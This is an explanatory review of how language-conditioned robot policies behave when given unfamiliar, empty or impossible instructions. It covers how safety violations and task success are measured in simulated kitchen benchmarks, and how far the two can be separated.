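# Can a robot stay safe when it misunderstands or fails its instruction? Safety and task success in language-conditioned agents

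## Instructions, task success and safety: the basic concepts

A language-conditioned embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated robot, whose behaviour depends on an instruction given in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the stove". People word their requests in many ways, so such a robot will eventually receive an instruction that its training did not cover. It may then do the wrong thing, or nothing useful. Some failures are harmless, such as picking up the wrong cup, but others can hurt someone or break something, such as dragging a pan of hot oil off the stove. Researchers are now testing whether robots can fail harmlessly, and whether engineers can train, enforce and measure safety separately from task success. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from simulation.

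### From instruction to movement

Roboticists traditionally built separate modules for perception, planning and control. Many now use a vision-language-action model (VLA) instead, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns each image into a series of vectors. A language model, already trained on web text and images, combines those vectors with the words of the instruction and often with readings from the robot's joints. An action decoder converts the result into motor commands, such as a small movement of the gripper. Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out the whole chunk before the network processes another image, so the arm does not react if someone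 sets a glass in its path in the meantime.

A VLA is a policy π(a_t | o_≤t, l), which gives the probability of each action a_t at time t, given the observations o_≤t up to that time and the instruction l.

Some systems add a higher-level model that directs the policy. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a model that controls a humanoid robot's whole body and a separate reasoning model that talks with people and plans tasks lasting several minutes. Either model in such a system can misread a request, but only the higher-level one can answer in words. An ordinary VLA outputs only motion, so it cannot answer this way.

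Most VLAs learn by imitation, using a procedure called behaviour cloning. People steer a robot through tasks, often by remote control, and label each recording with an instruction. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising −Σ log π(a_t | o_≤t, l) over the demonstrations. This objective has no term for harm. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) also point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each demonstration starts with a task instruction and ends when the robot has completed the task, and that some teams delete the steps in which the robot stands still. The data therefore contain no example in which the right action is to hold still, and the policy produces an action chunk for every input, sensible or not.

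Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The robot acts, a reward function scores what happens, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A designer can make the reward function deduct points for harm, which plain imitation does not allow. But the robot has to make mistakes to learn from them, and on a physical robot those mistakes are expensive and sometimes dangerous. This is one reason so much of this work is done in simulators.

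### Instructions outside the training data

An out-of-distribution instruction is one unlike those in training. The term covers very different requests, and the safe response varies with them.

A paraphrase asks for a familiar task in new words. The robot should simply do the task.

A new feasible goal is harder, because the robot may misread it without any sign of trouble. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) reports a test of two VLAs on 90 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The scenes were familiar from training, but the instructions were new. Of the instructions that led to at least one failure, an annotator judged that one model had misunderstood 47% and the other 50%. For example, a policy asked for "the middle bowl" took the bowl in the middle of the camera image, when the phrase meant the middle of the row on the table. Ideally, the robot does the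 task, or asks for clarification when the wording leaves doubt. But a policy that confidently reaches for the wrong bowl gives no cue to ask, so the practical requirement is only that the robot does no damage, whatever it ends up doing.

Some requests are impossible for any robot to carry out in the current scene. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) sorts the instructions that a robot should not execute as given into eight kinds. Some refer to a missing object ("give me the rubber duck", with no duck in sight). Others are physically impossible (put a keyboard into a cup), contradictory (hand over the block without touching it) or based on a false premise (turn off a monitor that is already off). The list also includes ambiguous requests, which become feasible once the speaker supplies a detail. In the paper, the right response in all these cases is abstention, which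 means that the robot withholds execution and says it is unsure or asks for clarification. A VLA needs an added means of abstaining, such as the special reject token described in *RationalVLA* (2025), which the model can output when an instruction is defective.

A robot sometimes has to move before it can correctly abstain. When an instruction names an absent object, Jang and colleagues expect no movement, which is reasonable on a tabletop in full view of the camera. In a building, the robot has to search first. *VLN-NF* (2026) is a navigation benchmark for this situation, in which the correct response is to report "not found" after a search. Just adding a "not found" action to an existing navigation model could make it stop searching too early.

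Garbled or empty input comes from ordinary faults, such as a speech recogniser dropping a sentence or a microphone picking up a nearby conversation. The safe response is not to start. Jang and colleagues count an episode as a non-start only if the arm moves less than 5 cm, touches nothing and completes no task. If the robot is already working, stopping may not be safe. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned that suddenly stopping "may be anything but passive", as when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

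Finally, a hazardous request may be both clear and feasible, like an instruction to hand a knife to a baby. The robot should refuse, or do only the harmless part. Understanding the words, without any other safeguard, makes matters worse here, because a robot that misunderstood them might do less harm.

### Success, safety cost and the four outcomes

In simulation, success is a yes-or-no test on the state of the world, such as whether the bowl is on the stove. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the instructed task.

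Safety cost is a count or weighted sum of safety violations in an episode, scored apart from the task reward. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, the cumulative cost of an episode is

C = Σ_k Σ_t c_k(s_t, a_t),

where s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t the action, and c_k the cost for breaking the k-th safety condition. A break normally adds 1. Under this count a robot that scrapes along a wall for twenty steps can run up twenty times the cost of one that knocks over a knife in a single step, so the total is a poor guide to severity.

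*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores near misses as well as violations. It measures a margin for each hazard, such as the distance between the gripper and a hot zone minus the smallest safe distance. Cost starts to build up when the margin gets small, but a violation occurs only when the margin drops below zero, so an episode can have a high cost and no violation. In one simulated episode, the robot lifted a pot successfully but spent about 62% of the time too close to at least one hazard. It came close to the heat for long stretches without crossing that limit, but it did cross a clearance limit. Because benchmarks differ in whether they score near misses, their costs are not comparable.

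Lyu and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, based on whether the robot succeeded and whether it committed a violation. Suppose the instruction is "move the saucepan from the back burner to the sink". The front burner is lit, and a wine glass stands near the edge of the counter. The safety conditions are that the gripper stays out of the hot zone above the lit burner and that the glass stays upright.

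| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | *Safe success:* the arm carries the pan around the lit burner and sets it in the sink. | *Unsafe success:* the arm takes the short way through the hot zone and sets the pan in the sink. |
| **Task not completed** | *Safe failure:* the gripper closes beside the handle, the arm draws back, and the pan stays where it was. | *Unsafe failure:* the gripper misses the handle, and the arm swings on and knocks the glass to the floor. |

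A success rate does not distinguish safe outcomes from unsafe ones. The four outcomes do, but "safe failure" is still a broad category. It includes a robot that held still, one that tried and missed, and one that neatly put the kettle in the sink instead. The last is behaviour substitution, which means carrying out a familiar task in place of the one the instruction names. The person who wanted the kettle left alone may not regard it as safe. When an instruction is impossible, every episode is a failure by definition, so safe failure is the best available result and a success rate of zero does not mean the robot performed badly.

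### Why safety might be separable

The reward for a task, r(s, a, l), has to depend on the instruction l. Setting the pan in the sink earns reward under "move the pan to the sink" but none under "put the glass on the shelf". A physical hazard is a danger that one can define without the instruction, so its cost, c(s, a), does not depend on l. A gripper in the hot zone incurs the same cost under every instruction. Zhang and colleagues set up their training problem this way, with l in the reward and absent from the costs. This difference is the main reason to expect that a robot could lose track of its task and still behave safely.

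The idea is much older than VLAs. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) drew on Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being to propose "dont-disturb" constraints for planning programs. These constraints require any protected condition that holds at the start to hold after every action, whatever the goal, and they override human orders. In one example, a road robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, which in present terms is an unsafe success. Their planner could check each action in advance because they assumed complete and correct knowledge of the initial state and fully predictable effects, neither of which a robot working from camera images has.

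Later work applied this idea to learning. Amodei and colleagues observed that a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals but should both avoid knocking over furniture. They suggested training the side-effect component with separate parameters so that it could transfer between tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designers should specify safety separately from the task. They noted that a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies regardless of what the agent is building, and conjectured that this separation would make safety easier to transfer between tasks.

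One limit of the argument is that some hazards depend on the instruction l. Picking up a knife is harmless if the instruction is "put the knife in the drawer", but it is the first step towards an injury if the instruction is "give the knife to the baby". The state and the action are identical at that moment, so no cost function c(s, a) can distinguish the two cases. This is a semantic hazard, a danger that depends on what the objects, people and request mean, and its cost has to be c(s, a, l).

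The other limit applies even to purely physical hazards. Although the cost function c doesn't depend on the instruction l, the expected cost of an episode does, because it is the average of Σ c(s_t, a_t) over actions that the policy chose after processing l. A strange instruction can therefore send the arm somewhere it never went in training, perhaps toward the wine glass. Leaving l out of c makes separation possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given policy achieves it.

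Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety is part of competence at perception, grounding and control, not a separable constraint. In their simulated tests, the strongest of four fully evaluated policies succeeded in 48% of episodes and committed a safety violation in 21%, while the weakest succeeded in 32% and committed a violation in 49%. We would expect this pattern if poor perception and control caused both task failures and safety violations. But the comparison cannot show what separate safety training would do, because none of the policies had any.

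### Three meanings of "decoupling"

Zhang and colleagues described the safety behaviour of their trained policy as "largely decoupled from task success". "Decoupled" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

*Stability* means that safety stays at the same level when task success falls, for example because the instructions become unfamiliar. Testing for it requires at least two sets of episodes, run under different conditions.

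*Independence* means that, within one set of episodes, violations are no more likely in failures than in successes. The strongest policy that Lyu and colleagues tested does not meet this standard, since violations occurred in 12.5% of its successes and 28.8% of its failures.

*Separate enforcement* is a system design in which a component that never reads the instruction checks each proposed action and changes or blocks the dangerous ones. This component is called a safety filter when it sits outside the policy.

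Safety can be stable or independent of task success without being both, as two made-up examples show. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes with familiar instructions and in 20 of 100 with new ones, and commits a violation in 10 episodes of each set. Its safety is stable because the violation rate stays the same, but if all the violations fall in failed episodes, safety is not independent of success in either set. Another robot might commit violations in 5% of both successful and failed episodes under familiar instructions, and in 30% of both under new ones. Its safety is independent of success within each set, but it is not stable.

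None of the three implies that violations are rare. A robot is both stable and independent if it breaks something in 40% of its episodes, whatever the instruction and whether or not it succeeds. A filter that guards only the lit burner will enforce its rule without reading the instruction, but it will still let the arm sweep the glass off the counter.

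## What robot policies do with instructions they cannot follow

Policies trained by imitation hardly ever stand still when they receive an instruction they cannot use, although doing so would make most of their failures safe. In simulation, they start moving even when the instruction is empty, garbled or impossible, and they often go on to complete a task that nobody requested.

### Why imitation produces movement on any input

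Demonstrations contain no example of holding still, and the behaviour-cloning objective scores a policy only on the instructions paired with them. It therefore does not measure how the policy responds to an empty string or a request for a missing object. The policy's response to such an input comes from weights trained only to reproduce purposeful movement.

Teams have a good reason to delete the pauses from their recordings, since training on them can make a policy freeze. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an openly released VLA, describes removing every step in which the arm barely moves and the gripper does not change. Without this cleaning, the policy copied the pauses and froze indefinitely at certain points. *VLA-OS* (2025) adopts the same procedure. Keeping the pauses would probably not prevent unwanted starts, though, because each pause comes with a valid instruction. A policy would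 learn from them to hesitate in the middle of a task, not to stay still when it has no task.

### Six policies without a usable instruction

Jang and colleagues tested such inputs on six checkpoints (saved versions of trained networks) from five model families. They used LIBERO-Goal, the part of the LIBERO benchmark in which ten tasks share one kitchen layout, with a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle, some cream cheese, a cabinet, a stove and a wine rack. Each checkpoint ran from the same 200 starting states, 20 for each task, with the same random seeds, so that only the instruction changed. After every step, up to a limit of 300, the simulator checked whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks, including the nine that a normal evaluation would not check.

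When the instruction was empty, every checkpoint moved the robot in every episode. The gripper nearly always touched something, and five of the six checkpoints completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes.

| Checkpoint | Success with the normal instruction | Some task completed with an empty instruction | Most frequent completion with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | Bowl on plate |
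| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the team | 92.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on rack |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 96.0% | 43.5% | Bowl on top of cabinet |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | Bowl on plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | Stove turned on |

SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but its gripper went to the stove and touched it before anything else in 198 of the 200 episodes. When the instruction was "do something", it touched nothing in 153 episodes, though the arm still moved in all of them, reaching a median of 42 cm from its starting point. SmolVLA was also the weakest checkpoint on ordinary instructions, so its low completion rate may only reflect poor skill. The other five checkpoints completed tasks about as often with "do something" or the nonsense string "xxx" as with an empty instruction.

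An ordinary success rate doesn't show this behavior. Each starting state belongs to one of the ten tasks, and a normal evaluation checks only that task. With an empty instruction, the fine-tuned GR00T checkpoint completed some task in 63.0% of episodes but the task being checked in only 6.5%, so a normal evaluation would make the robot look as if it rarely did anything.

The default behaviour is also hard to predict. The six checkpoints tended to perform different tasks in the same 200 scenes, so the scene alone does not determine the task. Even with the same checkpoint and starting state, the outcome often changed with the random noise that the policy uses to generate actions. In repeat runs of the GR00T checkpoints, two noise seeds gave the same outcome in only 47% to 65% of cases.

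Jang and colleagues then gave the two GR00T checkpoints requests that name objects in the scene but describe actions the robot cannot perform, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither checkpoint held still in any of 400 episodes. The fine-tuned one completed some task in 61.0% of episodes and the official one in 73.0%. The fine-tuned checkpoint also completed a task in 63.5% of episodes when requests named absent objects, such as "open the refrigerator door" in a kitchen without a refrigerator.

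### Language selects the task but does not control the start

A further test on the two GR00T checkpoints shows that they do not ignore language altogether. Jang and colleagues started the robot in a state from one of the ten tasks and gave it the instruction for another. The fine-tuned checkpoint completed the instructed task in 92.0% of episodes and the official one in 96.0%, about as often as with the normal instruction. With an empty instruction, from the same states, they completed that task only 3.0% and 5.0% of the time. The instruction strongly influenced which task the robot carried out but did not affect whether it started to move.

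Other teams have replicated the first half of this finding on more policies. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal and found that two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, each completed the instructed task in 97% of episodes. In a similar test by Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), reported in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, every model completed the requested task in 75.8% to 98.8% of episodes and never completed the original one. The second half has broad support for empty and nonsense input, since all six of Jang and colleagues' checkpoints moved every time they received it. For impossible requests, the evidence comes from two checkpoints that share an architecture. All of Jang and colleagues' results come from one simulated kitchen.

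An instruction can be thought of as selecting from a list of tasks the policy learned in training, which doesn't include doing nothing. Xie and Alanwar gradually degraded the instruction and found that this selection weakened. In swapped episodes, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task 74% of the time with only the content words left, and 67% with words dropped at random. With gibberish or an empty string, the rate fell to between 10% and 13%, and the policy succeeded only because its default task, such as turning on the stove, sometimes happened to be the instructed one.

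In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 by changing either the instruction or the scene so that success usually required a new action. Human annotators watched 381 episodes. In 69% of them, the robot carried out a familiar behaviour, usually the original task, sometimes another task from training, and occasionally a mixture. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%. Only 4% showed no coherent movement. A second annotator labelled 117 of the episodes and agreed with the first on whether the behaviour was familiar in about nine in ten.

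In nine episodes, Chen and colleagues put a different object in the target's usual place and then shifted it by 10 cm. The arm adjusted to the shift every time and went for the wrong object, so the robot was not blindly replaying a recording. This has mixed implications for safety, because a policy that falls back on a practised task is less likely to swing its arm at random, but it uses its vision to complete the wrong task competently.

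### When the scene outweighs the instruction

A policy sometimes performs the wrong task even when the instruction is clear and the requested task is feasible. In LIBERO-Object, another part of the benchmark, each task has its own arrangement of objects on the table, so a policy can identify the task from the layout alone. When Xie and Alanwar swapped in an instruction for a different task, OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0% to 1% of episodes and the scene's usual task in 97% to 100%. Replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference to its success on the usual task.

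This explains an earlier result that seems to conflict with the LIBERO-Goal tests, because that result comes from a task in LIBERO-Object, where a policy does not need the instruction. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a meaningless string, and the policy's movements hardly changed. When they removed the bottle of dressing, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle normally stood. They concluded that the instruction contributed little to the policy's decisions. Chen and colleagues also report that, in the tests with paraphrases and new tasks, the evaluation code released with *LIBERO-PRO* gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the altered task. New-task scores from that code are therefore not evidence that a policy ignores language.

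The training objective permits this reliance on layout. Chen and colleagues point out that in the LIBERO training data, the instruction usually identifies the task. Outside LIBERO-Goal, the scene alone usually identifies it too, so a policy that uses only the scene to choose a task can match the demonstrations as well as one that reads the instruction. The two policies behave differently only when someone asks for something unusual in a familiar scene.

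When the scene and the instruction both identify the task during training, however, a policy may learn to rely on either. Xie and Alanwar tried to create a scene shortcut in LIBERO-Goal by painting a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with one colour for each task. The policy did not learn the code. When the square and the instruction disagreed, it completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. They attribute this to the base model's existing ability to use the instruction, which left little for the square to add. The training recipe also affects which cue a policy follows. When given a swapped instruction on LIBERO-Object, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

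*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the same conflict with new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. On average, π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of episodes and the old training task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. In one group of tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up in that scene, and average success across three models rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The robots had part of the skill they needed, but the presence of the familiar object kept them from using it on the requested one.

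The same thing happens on physical robots. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) set up six real scenes and asked for a visible, reachable object other than the usual one. π0.5 went for the usual object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. In simulation, four policies did so in 86.5% to 98.3%. Jiang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the policies' internal activations, and these identified the newly requested object with high accuracy. The networks had encoded the request, but it rarely determined which object the arm reached for. A developer who checks only whether a network has encoded an instruction could therefore wrongly expect the robot to follow it.

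### Attempts to make the robot hold still

One response is to strengthen the influence of language. Fang and colleagues do this by computing one action with the instruction, a_cond, and one without it, a_uncond, and then exaggerating the difference:

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond),

where a value of ω above 1 gives the instruction more weight. In its simplest form, which needs no extra training, this raised π0.5's success on the new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8%. It cannot prevent an unwanted start. If the instruction is empty, a_cond and a_uncond are the same apart from random noise, the bracket is close to zero, and the robot carries out a_uncond, which is its default behaviour.

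Another simple safeguard is to block the motors until a command arrives. Jang and colleagues calculated from their recorded episodes that, for π0.5, this would have prevented all 188 task completions under an empty instruction. It would still have allowed 180 completions under "do something" and 173 under "xxx", because it checks only that some text is present. They also tested three remedies meant to do better.

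Jang and colleagues put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. No checkpoint held still in any episode without a real task, and three completed unrequested tasks more often than before. When there was a real task, the added sentence cut SmolVLA's success from 75.5% to 1.0%. Extra text probably harms this model whatever it means, since its success also dropped by 61.6 percentage points when Ide and colleagues added two neutral words to the normal LIBERO-Goal instructions. Jang and colleagues tried only one wording, but the outcome fits the way these policies learn. Their training never teaches them to treat a sentence as a condition on whether to act, so the added words just change which task the robot attempts.

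**A gate on the first action.** Here the policy produces two action chunks from the same first image, one for the given instruction and one for an empty string. The gate measures how far apart they are:

d(l) = (1/H) Σ_h ‖(a_h(l) − a_h(∅)) / σ‖,

where a_h(l) is the h-th of the H actions in the chunk for instruction l, ∅ is the empty string, and σ scales each dimension of the action by its normal variation. If d(l) is no greater than a threshold τ, the arm stays still for the whole episode. To set τ, the team repeated the same instruction with different random noise and chose a value larger than 95% of the resulting differences.

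The gate worked well for five of the six checkpoints. The arm stayed still in 96% to 100% of episodes without a real task, and the gate wrongly blocked at most 5% of normal instructions. For the fine-tuned GR00T checkpoint, the median distance was 0.175 for "xxx", below the threshold of 1.179, and 2.670 for normal instructions, above it.

On π0.5 the gate wrongly blocked 22.0% of normal instructions, which cut success from 96.0% to 73.5%, and wrongly let through 34.0% of the "xxx" episodes, most of which ended in a completed task. The blocked instructions came mainly from three tasks, including the one that π0.5 most often carries out by default. This is a weakness of the design, because the first actions for the default task look much like those for no instruction, and the gate has little basis for telling the two apart.

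The gate also has to run at the very start. On the fine-tuned GR00T checkpoint, 11.1% of pairs of different instructions produced chunks within the threshold on the first image, but 94.6% did by step 75, so a gate that kept checking would stop the robot in the middle of legitimate work. Jang and colleagues report gate results only for normal, empty, neutral and nonsense instructions. An impossible request could easily change the first action enough to pass the gate.

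**Training the policy to hold still.** The team fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on 200 demonstrations. They replaced each sample's instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters with 15% probability, and in those cases set the target action to no movement. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

None of the three resulting policies completed a task in 1,800 episodes with empty, neutral or nonsense input, and they almost never touched anything. Success on normal instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%. Whether the arm stayed in place depended on the seed. With new neutral sentences included, one policy met the 5 cm criterion for holding still in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, depending on the input, and another did so in 1.0% to 57.0%. The policies produced tiny movements that added up over 300 steps. A drift of a few centimetres in free space is a much smaller problem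 than an unrequested grasp, but it could still matter beside someone's hand.

The training failed completely on requests for absent objects. All three policies moved in every such episode and completed some task in 66% to 70% of them, about the same as the comparison policy trained without the hold-still samples. Fine-tuning had taught them to recognise text that does not look like a task, but "Open the refrigerator door" looks like a task, and only the image shows that there is no refrigerator. To learn to hold still in these cases, a policy would need training examples in which the same sentence calls for movement in one scene and stillness in another. The hold-still samples paired stillness only with text that was meaningless in every scene.

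### New instructions from familiar parts

Jang and colleagues counted unrequested tasks but did not measure harm. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on harm in *OGAM*, again from LIBERO-Goal. They filled the sentence patterns of the benchmark's instructions, such as "put … on …" and "open …", with objects from the scene, which gave 234 candidate instructions. They kept 90 that together covered every action-object, action-destination and object-destination pair, then removed three that were already benchmark tasks. A language model labelled 24 of the remaining 87 as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous. A human reviewer who did not see these labels agreed on 74, and most of the disagreements were about whether "put X in Y" makes sense when Y is not a container.

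OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5 attempted all 87 instructions and followed none of them, including the 24 that were feasible. Yet all four had completed the ten original tasks, and they succeeded on 48% to 92% of paraphrases of those tasks. This is consistent with the policies using an instruction to choose among tasks they learned in training. Their near-perfect results with swapped instructions came from sentences they had seen in training, and they failed when the same words and objects were combined in new ways.

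Reviewers tagged what OpenVLA did in each of the 87 episodes, and an episode could have more than one tag. In 43 episodes, the robot carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training (behaviour substitution). For instance, when an instruction named the plate, the robot tended to handle the bowl, as in the training task "put the bowl on the plate". In 42 episodes, it interacted with objects the instruction had not mentioned. It froze or idled in only 12.

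In 13 episodes the robot created a hazard that nobody had asked for. It tipped over the wine bottle three times during failed grasps, dropped a bowl from a height, and squeezed the cream cheese between the plate and the stove while repeating a pushing movement from training. When told to "put the rack in the stove", it switched the stove on and left it unattended. These hazards were about as common with feasible instructions (4 of 24) as with infeasible ones (9 of 62), so screening out impossible requests would not have eliminated them. Darwish and colleagues instead propose a monitor that stops an episode when the policy's visual attention differs from the pattern of a successful run.

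The evidence on harm is limited. The detailed tags cover only OpenVLA, which coped worst with paraphrases, in one scene with fixed object positions. Reviewers judged hazards by eye rather than with a numerical safety cost. The test had only one hazardous instruction, so it gives almost no information about refusal. Still, all 87 episodes were task failures, and hazards were slightly more common among them than idleness, so a failed task is not evidence that the robot safely did nothing.

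Most of the 87 failures had no hazard tag, in large part because of the tasks available. Moving a bowl onto a plate is harmless in most kitchens, and in Jang and colleagues' experiment, 53 of the 61 tasks that Fast-WAM completed with an empty instruction were of this kind. In the same kitchen, also without an instruction, the fine-tuned GR00T checkpoint turned on the stove in 45 of 200 episodes.

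## How to measure whether safety and success are separate

Darwish and colleagues found hazards in 13 of 87 failed episodes. Without successful episodes for comparison, this result cannot establish whether failing made harm more likely. A proper test must include both successful and failed episodes, and score safety violations regardless of whether the robot finished the task.

### The gap between failures and successes

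The simplest measure compares how often violations occur in failed and successful episodes:

Δ = P(unsafe | failure) − P(unsafe | success).

Here P(unsafe | failure) is the share of failed episodes that contain at least one violation. If Δ is zero, safety is independent of success in that set of episodes. If Δ is positive, failed episodes are more likely to contain a violation than successful ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same relationship by correlating safety cost with success, but neither measure tests stability.

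The four outcomes that Lyu and colleagues report are enough to calculate Δ. They made the 66 scenarios in their benchmark, ForesightSafety-VLA, by altering ordinary tasks in the RoboTwin simulator. They added hazards such as heated cookware, tightened limits such as the clearance around fragile objects, or required steps in a certain order, such as opening something before inserting an object.

OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest of the four policies with full results, failed in 52% of episodes and succeeded in 48%. Unsafe failures made up 15% of all episodes, and unsafe successes made up 6%. Dividing 15 by 52 and 6 by 48 shows that, as mentioned earlier, 28.8% of its failures and 12.5% of its successes were unsafe, a gap of about 16 percentage points. For ACT, a behaviour-cloning policy and the weakest of the four, the figures are 54.4% and 37.5%, a gap of about 17 points. The gap is 18 points for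 RDT and 19 for Diffusion Policy.

Safety and success were not independent for any of the four policies, and the weaker policies failed more dangerously. The gap between the violation rates in failures and successes was nearly the same for OpenVLA-OFT and ACT, although ACT committed violations three times as often as OpenVLA-OFT when it succeeded and almost twice as often when it failed. The gap is therefore informative only alongside both rates.

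### Why pooled figures mislead

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the SafeVLA training method, shows a much larger gap. The benchmark applies safety rules to episodes from LIBERO and from RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and has no tasks of its own.

There are eight kinds of rule, written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measurements over time. One requires that no bystander object ever moves more than 5 mm from where it started. Others limit contact force to 200 newtons and the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees, or forbid the arm from touching itself. For each rule, the software finds the worst margin in the episode,

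ρ = min_t (limit − measured value at time t),

and the episode is unsafe if any ρ is negative. Some tasks can't be done without breaking a rule, so the team switched off the rules that conflict with them. The tilt rule, for instance, does not apply when the task is to slide a wine bottle into a rack.

A policy can complete its tasks and still act unsafely. On LIBERO, the 15 policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time broke a rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe.

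Across 18,000 episodes from both sources, Fan and colleagues found violations in 58% of failures and 22% of successes, a gap of 36 points. This pooled figure is hard to interpret because difficult tasks can cause both more failures and more violations. Suppose a robot attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, completing 90 of the easy tasks and 40 of the hard ones. Whether or not it succeeds, it commits a violation in 20% of easy episodes and 50% of hard ones. The gap is zero within each group, but when the groups are combined, violations occur in 32 of 70 failures (46%) and 38 of 130 successes (29%), entirely because hard tasks make up a larger share of the failures.

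The real data have a similar imbalance. The published averages imply that about two thirds of the pooled failures came from RoboCasa-365 and about nine tenths of the successes from LIBERO, so the pooled comparison is mostly between RoboCasa-365 failures and LIBERO successes. On RoboCasa-365 alone, the rates are about 58% for failures and 46% for successes, a gap of only about 13 points. On LIBERO they are roughly 56% and 19%, so a gap remains. But the LIBERO figures combine four groups of tasks and 18 policies, and the three weakest policies account for more than half of the failures.

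Difficulty also inflates the relationship between success and safety when policies are compared. Fan and colleagues measured this relationship with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.58 for pairs of results from different groups of tasks and 0.34 for pairs from the same group. The most successful policy was also the safest in only two of the five groups.

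### Gaps for individual policies

A fairer comparison takes one policy and one benchmark at a time. Let s be the success rate, a the share of episodes without a violation, and u the share that are unsafe successes. Then

P(unsafe | success) = u / s, and P(unsafe | failure) = (1 − a − u) / (1 − s).

For π0.5 on RoboCasa-365, s is 42.3%, a is 51.2% and u is 19.8%. Violations therefore occurred in 19.8/42.3 = 46.8% of its successes and 29.0/57.7 = 50.3% of its failures. The table shows the same calculation for nine policies, using the rates that Fan and colleagues published. Each policy ran 900 episodes across 18 kinds of task.

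| Policy | Success rate (published) | Unsafe share of failures (calculated) | Unsafe share of successes (calculated) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 64.5% | 38.0% | 26 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 50.3% | 46.8% | 4 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 49.2% | 46.4% | 3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 47.2% | 62.5% | 55.7% | 7 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 53.6% | 52.6% | 45.9% | 7 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 55.0% | 41.1% | 14 |
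| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% | 4 |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 63.1% | 45.5% | 18 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 21 |

π0.5 comes close to independence. With 900 episodes, sampling error on its gap is about 7 points in either direction, so the true value could be zero. Yet it broke a rule in about half of its episodes, which is nobody's idea of a safe robot. π0 was far from independent, but its successes were the safest in the table. The largest gaps belong to the least successful policy and the two most successful ones, so overall skill does not predict the gap here.

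Even these figures combine different tasks, and the result can depend heavily on which tasks are included. For the original OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot has to pick out a bowl by its location, the published rates imply violations in 26 of 33 failures and 18 of 167 successes, a gap of 68 percentage points. In 25 of those failures the arm collided with itself, which never happened in a success. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, the corresponding figures are 23 of 118 failures and 18 of 82 successes, so violations were slightly more common in successes.

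Some tasks also push the gap downwards. When the task was to move an item from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy broke a rule. Failures cannot be more dangerous than that, so the gap for this task is zero or negative whatever the policy does when it fails. A better measure would calculate the gap for each task g and then take a weighted average:

Δ_matched = Σ_g w_g [P(unsafe | failure, g) − P(unsafe | success, g)].

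Repeating episodes from the same starting state would be better still, because some starting states, such as those with two bowls close together, can make both failure and contact more likely. For a training experiment, Fan and colleagues ran π0.5 eight times from each of 200 starting states. Only 23 of those 1,600 episodes failed, which is too few for a useful comparison, and other benchmarks on which policies nearly always succeed have the same problem.

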